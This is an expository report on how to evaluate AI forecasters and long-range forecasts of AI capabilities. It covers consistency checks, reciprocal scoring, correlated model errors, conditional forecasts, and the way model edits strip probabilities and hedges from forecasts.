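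Correlation between questions greatly affects how small a difference a test can detect. Suppose again that the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. With 40 independent questions, a tester could reliably detect a true difference of about 0.07. If the differences have a correlation of 0.3, the smallest reliably detectable difference rises to about 0.24, which is nearly the gap between a perfect forecaster and one who always answers 50%. The correlation may be lower when both forecasters answer the same questions, because a surprise that hurts both equally cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if one forecaster generally expects faster progress than the other, which is often the difference a tester wants to measure.

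Spreading the questions over time helps more than adding questions. If a tester asks eight questions a year for five years, and only questions from the same year are correlated, the 40 questions are worth about 13 independent ones, compared with about three if all 40 were asked in the same year. But companies replace their models every few months, so no current model will have a five-year record. A tester could score a company's whole series of forecasting systems, but would have to assume that new versions keep the strengths and weaknesses of the old ones.

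Another way is to ask questions that depend less on the overall pace, such as which of two methods will work better or which of two benchmarks will reach 90% first. If all of AI speeds up, both sides of the comparison usually benefit. This is one reason Wen and colleagues could collect 1,585 useful test questions from papers published within about a year, while a year of forecasts about benchmark records may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent questions. But a forecaster could answer every comparison correctly and still be years off about when any of the capabilities will arrive.

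## Judging forecasts that will not resolve for years

If a model gives a 30% chance that AI systems will be able to run a company by the end of 2035, nobody can calculate that forecast's Brier score until the event happens or the deadline passes. Many of the capability forecasts that matter most to planners take years to resolve. Researchers have therefore looked for checks they can do now, such as whether a model's forecasts contradict each other or whether other forecasters agree with the model.

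### Contradictions and sure losses

Suppose an evaluator asks a model, in separate conversations, how likely AI is to reach a milestone by each of two deadlines. The model gives a 40% chance by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance by the end of 2030. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because anything that happens by the end of 2028 has also happened by the end of 2030.

A bettor could profit if a model forecasts a 40% chance that AI reaches a milestone by 2028 but only a 30% chance by 2030. Each probability is then the price of a ticket that pays $1 if AI reaches the milestone by the deadline. The bettor sells a 2028 ticket for 40 cents and buys a 2030 ticket for 30 cents. The 2030 ticket pays whenever the 2028 ticket does, so the bettor keeps at least the 10-cent difference.

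| When AI reaches the milestone | Bettor pays on the 2028 ticket | Bettor collects on the 2030 ticket | Bettor's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| In 2029 or 2030 | $0 | $1 | $1.10 |
| Later or never | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The paper measures inconsistency as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of the tickets' face value. That is 5 cents here, because the two tickets have a combined face value of $2.

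If the model faces a sure loss, some change to its forecasts is also sure to improve their score. Changing both forecasts to 35% would lower the model's average Brier score whatever happened. The score would fall by 0.0525 if AI reached the milestone in 2029 or 2030, but by only 0.0025 otherwise. A contradiction therefore proves that the forecasts could be better, but not that they are far off.

### Are consistent models more accurate?

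*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that contradict themselves more also forecast worse. The researchers ran ten kinds of check on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using questions taken from forecasting sites or based on news articles. All the questions resolved in mid-2024, so they could also compute Brier scores. A set of forecasts fails a check if the contradiction is about as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, or worse. By this measure, the 40% and 30% in the example above would just fail.

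The researchers also wrote 900 questions that resolve no later than 2028 and ran GPT-4o on them. The table gives some of the results. A positive correlation means models with worse contradictions tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | GPT-4o's failures on 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 49% |
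| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | 37% |
| An event is no likelier than anything it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 66% |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

The check on conditional probabilities in the fourth row is the best guide to accuracy, and the check that catches the 2028 and 2030 mistake is a fairly poor one. Part of the correlation exists because better models are better at most things. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the figures for all ten checks combined.

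Andrews and Sarkar found a closer link between consistency and accuracy when they asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. But large differences in consistency came with only small differences in accuracy. The least consistent model's contradictions were about 100 times as large as the most consistent model's, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

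They also asked the model GPT-OSS-120B about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead. Its guaranteed loss was 0.8 cents per dollar at two years, 0.7 at five and 0.8 at ten, compared with 0.2 for the next day. A consistency check measures how well the answers fit together, and they can fit together equally well at any distance, so the similar losses don't show that the model can predict returns ten years ahead as well as two.

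The result depends heavily on how the evaluator asks the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one request, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared. When they asked the questions separately and mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, the contradictions got worse. An evaluator should ask each question in a fresh session. Otherwise, a developer could pass the check by showing the model all the questions at once.

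### Repairing contradictions

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a model's forecasts by adjusting its answers until they passed a consistency check. The model became more consistent on that check, but neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks reliably improved. So even if inconsistent models tend to be less accurate, making a model more consistent may not improve its forecasts.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. For each ForecastBench question, they had a model write related questions, such as one about the opposite event or one about the same event with a higher threshold. GPT-5.1 with web search then forecast each one and gave its reasons. They trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasons together and produce new probabilities. This improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%) and reduced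 contradictions by 82 to 90%.

Their comparisons suggest that most of the gain in accuracy didn't come from consistency itself. Without the written reasons, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved it by 6.6% but left about half of the contradictions. An untrained model given the same reconciling task removed every contradiction but made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

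Consistency alone doesn't determine which forecast should change. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with an election, and the same problem arises in the milestone example. If the true chances are 20% by 2028 and 30% by 2030, the second forecast was already right, and moving both to 35% makes it wrong. Their trained model decides by weighing the reasons, which it learned to do partly from questions that had already resolved. Questions about 2035 don't have outcomes yet, and the study didn't test whether the skill carries over to distant questions.

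A forecaster can also be consistent and badly wrong. One who gives 50% to every deadline passes the check on dates. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% would also be consistent. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI milestone a 5% chance by 2028, 10% by 2030 and 20% by 2035, while another gives it 60%, 80% and 95%. Both are consistent, but their forecasts would lead a planner to very different conclusions. If forecasters systematically expect AI to progress too slowly, consistency checks won't reveal it.

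### Scoring forecasters on what a panel will say

Another substitute for the outcome is the judgement of other good forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes that organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the reward falls as the squared error of that prediction grows. The organisers can pay out immediately, even on a question about the next century.

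Rewarding forecasters for matching another team's forecasts gives them a reason to look for the truth only if they expect the other team to look for it too. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next 100 years, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all win by answering zero without doing any research. But if they know that one of them always researches carefully, the others do best by working out what careful research would show.

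In an experiment, people scored by this method were about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Both groups were more accurate than a third group that had no incentive for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method makes people put in effort, but weaker evidence about distant forecasts, because the researchers could measure accuracy only on questions that had answers.

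Karger and colleagues also describe two ways the method can fail. A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased scores best by copying the bias, and one who finds an important but obscure fact has a reason to ignore it if the other team won't find it. To make both problems less likely, they recommend large teams of people with good forecasting records. But even forecasters with good records have often underestimated the pace of AI progress, so a team member who expected faster progress could lose points for reporting it.

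Language models would make the problem worse. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same in all five runs. One team of copies could therefore predict another team's answers almost perfectly, even if those answers were wrong.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute chose to settle one of the broadest questions in its LEAP survey by a panel's future judgment. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

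As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows, these are different quantities. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The survey scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

If the survey had scored answers by absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Her belief about AI is the same under either scoring rule, and neither answer equals it. Few people will do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. If so, some of the answers that make up the 23% are probabilities and others are shares of a vote.

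The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now gives the result as the share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. He added that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence and don't depend on this question.

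Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose one of the three, and calling it "slow" may lead people to think of it as the minimum.

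Counting votes in 2030 will show how well respondents predicted the panel, but not whether the panel is right. titotal recommends asking people directly for the chance of each scenario and adding separate, scoreable questions about the panel. That would separate their beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel.

### When several models agree

Agreement among several companies' models may be weak evidence that a forecast is accurate, because the models can make the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to one forecaster with some noise.

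That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because each error is the probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happen and two people each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every event, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.75.

Other studies avoid this problem and still find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at test questions that two models both answered wrongly. On one set, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

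Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared the forecasts themselves on 113 Metaculus questions and searched for the best combination of five. They used a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best team included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but leaving out either one lowered the score by less than 0.1 points because the two were similar enough to replace each other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points because its forecasts were less like the rest. The sample is small and the paper gives no error margins, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures.

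Five models that all forecast 2040 may be making the same mistake if the human forecasts in their shared training text were too cautious.

### Language models as graders

Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *AI Predicts AGI*, made an early attempt to have models grade long-range forecasts. They asked 16 leading models of the time how likely it was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities comparable to a person's across a wide range of tasks, would exist by late 2030. Reka-Core gave the lowest estimate, 3%, and GPT-4o the highest, 47.6%. The median was 12.5%. Each model then graded all the forecasts, including its own, against a list of criteria.

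The graders were consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that they applied similar standards, but not whether those standards reward accuracy, because the outcome is not yet known. If AGI arrives by the deadline, GPT-4o's forecast will get a Brier score of 0.27 and Reka-Core's 0.94. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.23 and about 0.001.

Davide and colleagues also saw support in an expert survey that gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2027. The models' forecast of 12.5% by 2030 was arguably more cautious, since it allowed three more years. The study is now mainly of historical interest because all 16 models are long out of date.

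Model judges also tend to favour their own output. In this study, each model grades its own forecast along with the others, so a model with that bias could rate its own above a more careful analyst's.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the formula for effective sample size, the ten provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the difference wasn't clear.

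Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers. For forecasts, these would be questions that have already resolved. A model grader may still help find a missing deadline or an arithmetic mistake in a long-range forecast, since a person can check both without waiting for the outcome.

### Splitting a long forecast into signposts

A signpost is an earlier event that would make a distant one more or less likely. Take the 30% chance that AI systems will be able to run a company by the end of 2035. A forecaster might choose as a signpost that, by the end of 2028, some model completes 80% of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month. Suppose she gives the signpost a 40% chance. She gives the 2035 event a 60% chance if AI reaches the signpost and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Together these give her overall forecast:

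0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

At the end of 2028, an evaluator can score the 40% forecast. Its Brier score will be 0.36 if AI has reached the signpost and 0.16 if it hasn't. The evaluator can also check whether the forecaster moves her 2035 forecast to about 60% or 10%, as she said she would, or has a good reason not to. Neither check would be possible in 2028 if she had given only a 30% forecast for 2035.

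A signpost is useful only if it would change the long forecast a lot. Another forecaster who also gives 30% for 2035 might move to 31% if AI reaches the signpost and 29% if it doesn't. Her score on the signpost in 2028 would then have almost no bearing on her 2035 forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports asking panelists in LEAP's spring 2026 wave for AGI dates and a year-end forecast of METR's time horizon. The METR forecast can provide an early check on the AGI dates, but only if panelists also say how each possible METR result would change their dates. Otherwise, a panelist whose METR forecast was much too low can keep the same AGI date without contradicting their earlier answers.

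Scores on signposts don't test the inference from those signposts to the long-term outcome. A forecaster might predict every software benchmark correctly and still misjudge how much harder it is to run a company.

### Conditional questions and long-range skill

The 60% and the 10% are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions in about 2025 and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition meant. The Institute's experts expected gradual improvement and thought that models were still behind top superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark and expected results within months.

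GPT-4o's answers about 2028 are consistent with this, since they failed the conditional check 66% of the time. Paleka and colleagues also checked whether the model's forecasts for an event with and without a condition averaged out to its overall forecast, as the 60% and 10% do above. The forecasts failed this check 35% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and these checks measure contradictions rather than accuracy.

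Scoring conditional forecasts takes more questions than scoring ordinary ones, because only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 60% chance if AI reaches a signpost and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and she thinks AI probably won't reach it. If she is right, the evaluator has to discard the 60% and score the 10%.

A conditional forecast can also mislead people who want to know the effect of a policy. Suppose a model forecasts that AI is more likely to reach a milestone by 2035 if governments start to license large training runs by 2028. The forecast could be right even if licensing slows AI down, because governments are more likely to act if AI is already advancing quickly. To test whether models can tell causes from correlations, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one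 thing and see what follows. Results from the game may not carry over to AI policy.

Astral Codex Ten cites a single study of long-range forecasting skill, which looked at 25-year forecasts, all made by people. The ideal test for a model would be to remove all its knowledge of modern events and then ask it to forecast them. Such a model would know much less than the systems people use now, so even a good result might be weak evidence about the quality of today's forecasts for 2035.

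## What revision by a language model changes: the number, the wording and the reader's trust

When a language model helps an analyst revise a forecast, it can change the probability, the meaning of the wording or how convincing the forecast seems. These effects need separate tests because a revision can improve one and worsen another. For example, a model's advice might lead an analyst to a more accurate probability, but its edit might then remove that number from her report.

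### People forecasting with a model's help

For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as a stock index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

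The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately poor one reduced it by 28%. The difference between the two assistants wasn't significant, and the poor one came out ahead only because of one question about the Bitcoin network's computing power. The right answer was a huge number, and many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The poor assistant's users gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

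It is still odd that the poor assistant helped, because its own forecasts were very inaccurate. When asked how many AI papers would appear on a large preprint site in December, it gave an answer more than four times too high. Yet its users' average error was 0.47 on the study's standardised scale, compared with 0.68 in the control group and 0.30 with the good assistant, so they evidently didn't just copy its answer. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. The question about AI papers is the closest of the six to AI progress, but it doesn't measure what AI systems can do.

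The 24 to 28% advantage is over people who used a weak model, since everyone in the experiment had a model. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date. The result is good evidence that a model's advice could help ordinary forecasters in 2023, but it doesn't show how much current models help or whether they help experts.

An assistant can also make individuals more accurate but their combined forecast less accurate. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, Schoenegger and colleagues estimated that the error of the group's median forecast was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the poor assistant. The poor assistant may have pulled everyone in the same direction, so that their errors no longer cancelled out. With the Bitcoin question included, the poor assistant's group did best, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion. The possibility matters for AI forecasting because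 surveys such as LEAP usually report medians.

Spiro looked for this kind of influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what language models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, no significant influence from the models remained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, so it can't rule one out.

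### How people use the advice

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a newer and much smaller trial, in which 77 adults in Berkeley forecast probabilities for questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The questions would resolve between November 2025 and January 2026. Some participants had access to one of four language models, and Ming then sorted those participants by how they had used the model.

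| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Had no model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

People who used the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Judging by Ming's notes, they seem to have used it to support their first idea instead of challenging it. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the model were more accurate than any of the four models. Their score was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded it.

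Because Ming sorted people afterwards, the table doesn't show that anyone could do as well by copying the best group's method. The nine people in that group also scored much higher than the other model users on curiosity and intellectual humility. It is fairer to compare everyone who had a model with everyone who didn't. The 42 people with a model had an average error of about 0.136, only a little lower than the 0.147 of those without one and about two and a half times that of the models alone. Most people with a model would have done better by submitting its forecast unchanged.

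### When human judgement makes a forecast worse

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found that adding a person's judgement to a model's can lower accuracy. Language models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which of 30 technology ventures still raising money on Kickstarter would raise the most. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best person's had a correlation of 0.45. Merging those two rankings lowered the correlation from the model's 0.74 to 0.67.

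The researchers merged the finished rankings, so no person saw the model's ranking and revised it. The study therefore tests averaging, and Csaszar and colleagues say that people and models might still do better by working together.

Whether averaging helps depends on how accurate each forecaster is and how similar their errors are. Suppose that neither the person nor the model is biased, that the person's errors are typically r times as large as the model's, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. Averaging the two forecasts then gives a smaller squared error than the model alone if

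r² + 2ρr < 3

If the person's and the model's errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts beats the model's even when the person's errors are up to 1.7 times as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, that limit falls to 1.05 times. Giving the better forecaster more weight helps. But if the person's errors are r times as large as the model's and the correlation ρ is at least 1/r, moving the model's forecast towards the person's by any amount gains nothing.

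*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a person who doesn't know how good the model is. If the person and the model tend to err in opposite directions, the model's forecast is guaranteed to help as long as it is at least somewhat informative. If they tend to err in the same direction, it is guaranteed to help only when the model is good enough and the person's own forecast is poor enough.

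In a comparison of 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench with those of a GPT-5 model, the errors had a correlation of 0.96. Combining the human and model forecasts gave an error of 0.154, the same as recalibrating the human forecasts alone. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.50, but the combined error only fell to 0.153.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The shared outcome inflates the correlation, as in Spiro's comparison of three models. Also, the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514 before recalibration, about twice the error of always answering 50%. People do far better elsewhere on ForecastBench, so the sample may be unusual or the data may contain a mistake.

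Models don't always make good use of human forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested whether models revise in the right direction after reading news, and showing them the human crowd's current forecast did not measurably help. But on ForecastBench, seeing the market price made the baseline models much more accurate. A model may be able to repeat a good forecast without being able to judge how the latest news should change it.

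None of these experiments asked people to forecast AI capabilities. An organisation that makes such forecasts can collect its own evidence by recording the analyst's first estimate, the model's forecast and the published number for every question. On the OSWorld-Verified question, the analyst started at 0.6, the model gave 0.8 and she published 0.75. According to developers' published scores, the event happened, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.06. One question is too few to judge by, but from the scores on many questions she could tell whether to give the model's advice more weight or less.

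### How an edit loses a probability and a condition

Suppose an analyst writes, "There is a 30% chance that AI will be able to prepare a company's annual accounts unaided by the end of 2027, if compute keeps growing." Compute is the processing power available for training and running models. She asks a chatbot to make the sentence more readable, and it answers, "AI that prepares a company's accounts unaided could plausibly arrive by 2027."

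| Part of the forecast | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI can prepare annual accounts unaided | Nearly the same, but no longer limited to annual accounts |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | "By 2027", which could also mean the end of 2026 |
| Condition | Compute keeps growing | None |
| Probability | 30% | "Could plausibly" |

The new sentence is shorter and sounds reasonable, but nobody can give it a Brier score because the chatbot removed the 30%. Even if the chatbot had kept that number, dropping the condition that compute keeps growing would have changed the forecast. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that compute keeps growing, and gives AI a 4% chance of reaching the milestone if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17%, so a reader who sees 30% with no condition gets a number nearly twice as high. If compute stops growing,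 her original forecast is void, while the edited one still counts and will probably look like a mistake.

The original wording was also flawed, because "keeps growing" needs a measure and a threshold, such as the largest known training run at least doubling in size each year. An editor that flagged this would improve the forecast, as long as the analyst chose the threshold.

### What readers make of "possible"

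Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, from "impossible" to "certain", but generally gave higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The human average combines two readings, since some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others nearly 50%.

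"Plausibly" wasn't among the expressions, but suppose readers treat it like "possible" and infer 51%. If the analyst's forecast of 30% was right, the readers' expected Brier score would be 0.044 worse than the analyst's, which is the square of the difference between the two probabilities. That is more than twice the margin by which superforecasters beat the market on ForecastBench.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe that number, and then asked in a separate request what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's second number was off by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15 and GPT-5.4 nano's by 27. Always answering 50 would have given an average error of 25 points. So a 30% forecast may change considerably when one model turns it into words and another turns the words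 back into a number, even without any new evidence.

Context can also distort how a model interprets expressions of uncertainty. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it described a statement they treated as true. A model that tends to predict fast AI progress might therefore assign "possible" in a capability forecast a higher probability than the author meant.

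### How often models drop hedges and limits

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, rated whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. When the models paraphrased the scientific findings, 38% to 64% of the new versions differed in certainty from the originals. When they rewrote the findings as news, up to 75% did. Most of the models raised the certainty of claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

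The judge agreed with the consensus of human raters more closely than the average rater did. But people often disagree about such differences, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Repeated edits can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A forecast that goes from an analyst's notes to a report, a summary and a press release might pass through a model at every stage. Larger models weren't consistently better. Adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases of scientific findings from 51% to 40%. The changes then went in both directions about equally often, which removes the average bias but still leaves individual sentences altered.

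A language model can change a text's conclusion even when asked to correct grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The model had also received an expert's comments on the draft, which may have led it to change more than the grammar.

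Summaries by language models tend to leave out limits on a claim, such as a condition about compute. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B made claims broader than the original in 26 to 73% of cases, even when instructed to be accurate.

People who check a model's text sometimes add hedging that the model left out. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at 62,811 passages that clinicians replaced in AI-drafted medical notes. In 4,803 of them, the clinician added hedging to a passage that had none, and in 3,135 the clinician removed all the hedging in the draft. This may mean that the drafts were too confident, but clinicians also have legal reasons to write cautiously.

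None of these studies used capability forecasts, and the hedges they measured were mostly words. A model may be less likely to drop "30%" than "may", because a missing number is easier to notice. Until someone tests this, the studies are a reason to check every edited forecast, but they can't be used to estimate how often editing distorts a forecast.

### Whether a well-written forecast is too convincing

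A revision can also leave the probability and the claim intact but make readers trust the forecast more. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions, discussed them with a language model and answered again. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%, which was slightly too high because the model was right 75% of the time. They were also poor at telling when it was wrong. Their own accuracy improved, but only to 71%, so they would have done better to accept every answer the model gave.

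The style of an explanation also seems to affect readers' trust. Petridis and colleagues cite a study in which longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers whether or not the answers were accurate. Belem and colleagues cite evidence that people change their beliefs more when a model sounds confident. A model that turns an analyst's three rough sentences into a page of fluent argument could therefore lead readers to give her 30% forecast more weight without making the forecast more accurate.

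Written reasons have value. Csaszar et al. point out that colleagues can inspect and challenge a model's written reasoning more easily than an investor's gut feeling. Reasons also helped the model that Yuan et al. trained to reconcile contradictory forecasts. The concern is text that adds confidence or length but no new evidence.

Models that grade writing may also reward confident wording over properly stated uncertainty. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had three models review 504 scientific papers in versions that differed in how confident they sounded. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores that all three models gave. If an organisation uses a model to grade its forecasters' reports, the forecasters could learn to leave out uncertainty they ought to state.

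These experiments didn't use capability forecasts either. A direct test could pair each forecast on an unresolved question about AI capabilities with two explanations that give the same probability and evidence, one in the forecaster's words and one rewritten by a model. Readers would give their own probability before and after reading one explanation. If the rewritten version changed their probabilities more, the extra change would have to come from the style. Once the questions resolved, the researchers could check whether that extra change had made readers more accurate.

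### A before-and-after check

Loss of meaning in an edited forecast is easier to measure than accuracy, because an organisation can check for it without waiting for the outcome.

1. Before the edit, the forecaster records the event, deadline, conditions, probability and resolution rule separately from the text.
2. After the edit, someone compares the new text with that record, item by item. The forecaster decides what to do about any difference.
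3. One group of readers sees only the edited text and another sees only the original. Each reader states the event, deadline and conditions, and the probability they think the author meant, which may differ from their own opinion.
4. The organisation calculates how far the readers' answers are from the recorded probability.
5. When the question resolves, it scores both the original forecast and the probabilities that readers inferred from the edited text.

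For the fourth step, let q be the recorded probability, m the average of the readers' answers and v the variance of those answers. If q is right, the average reader's expected Brier score is worse than the forecaster's by

(m − q)² + v

The first term measures whether the edit shifted readers' answers overall, and the second measures how much readers disagree. Suppose half the readers take "could plausibly" to mean 5% and the other half 55%. Their average is 30%, so the first term is zero, but the second is 0.0625. The loss would be smaller, at 0.04, if every reader had inferred 50%. An organisation that looked only at the average would conclude that the edit was harmless.

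The test readers should be people, at least if the forecast is meant for people. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that most models interpret expressions of uncertainty much as people do, but at least one model setting gave less varied answers than a human population. A model used as the test reader could therefore miss disagreement among human readers. If people's answers typically vary by 20 percentage points, a test needs about 63 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift. That is too many for every sentence in a report, but feasible for a headline forecast or for testing an editing tool on a sample of forecasts before adopting it.

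The scores in the fifth step can be misleading for a single question. If compute keeps growing and AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2027, the analyst's 30% will get a Brier score of 0.49, while a reader who inferred 51% will get 0.24. The edit will seem to have improved the forecast, although it only misreported it in a way that happened to be closer to the outcome.

An easier precaution is to not let the model edit the forecast. The analyst can put the event, deadline, condition and probability on a separate line, have the model edit only the explanation, and paste the line back unchanged. Someone still has to check that the explanation agrees with the forecast, because a reader who sees "30%" above a page of confident argument may remember the argument and forget the number.

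## Track records and provenance: what made the forecast, and when

Readers can better judge an analyst's 30% forecast if they know how accurate her earlier forecasts were. This is fairly simple with a person, because the same analyst made both the old forecasts and the new one. A forecasting system, however, can switch to a different model, prompt or search service between questions and still keep its name. Its readers therefore need each forecast's provenance, a verifiable record of who or what made it, with what inputs, and when.

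### What a track record belongs to

Metaculus names its own simple bots after their parts. The best of them in the Spring 2026 tournament was metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews, which combines OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort with articles from the news service AskNews. Metaculus reports that it averaged 11.3 on the peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster does than others on the same questions. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 at high effort and 6.5 without that setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9 and 6.2. The margins of error are about three points either way, so each difference could be due to chance. Even so, a model's record at high effort shouldn't be treated as its record at a lower setting.

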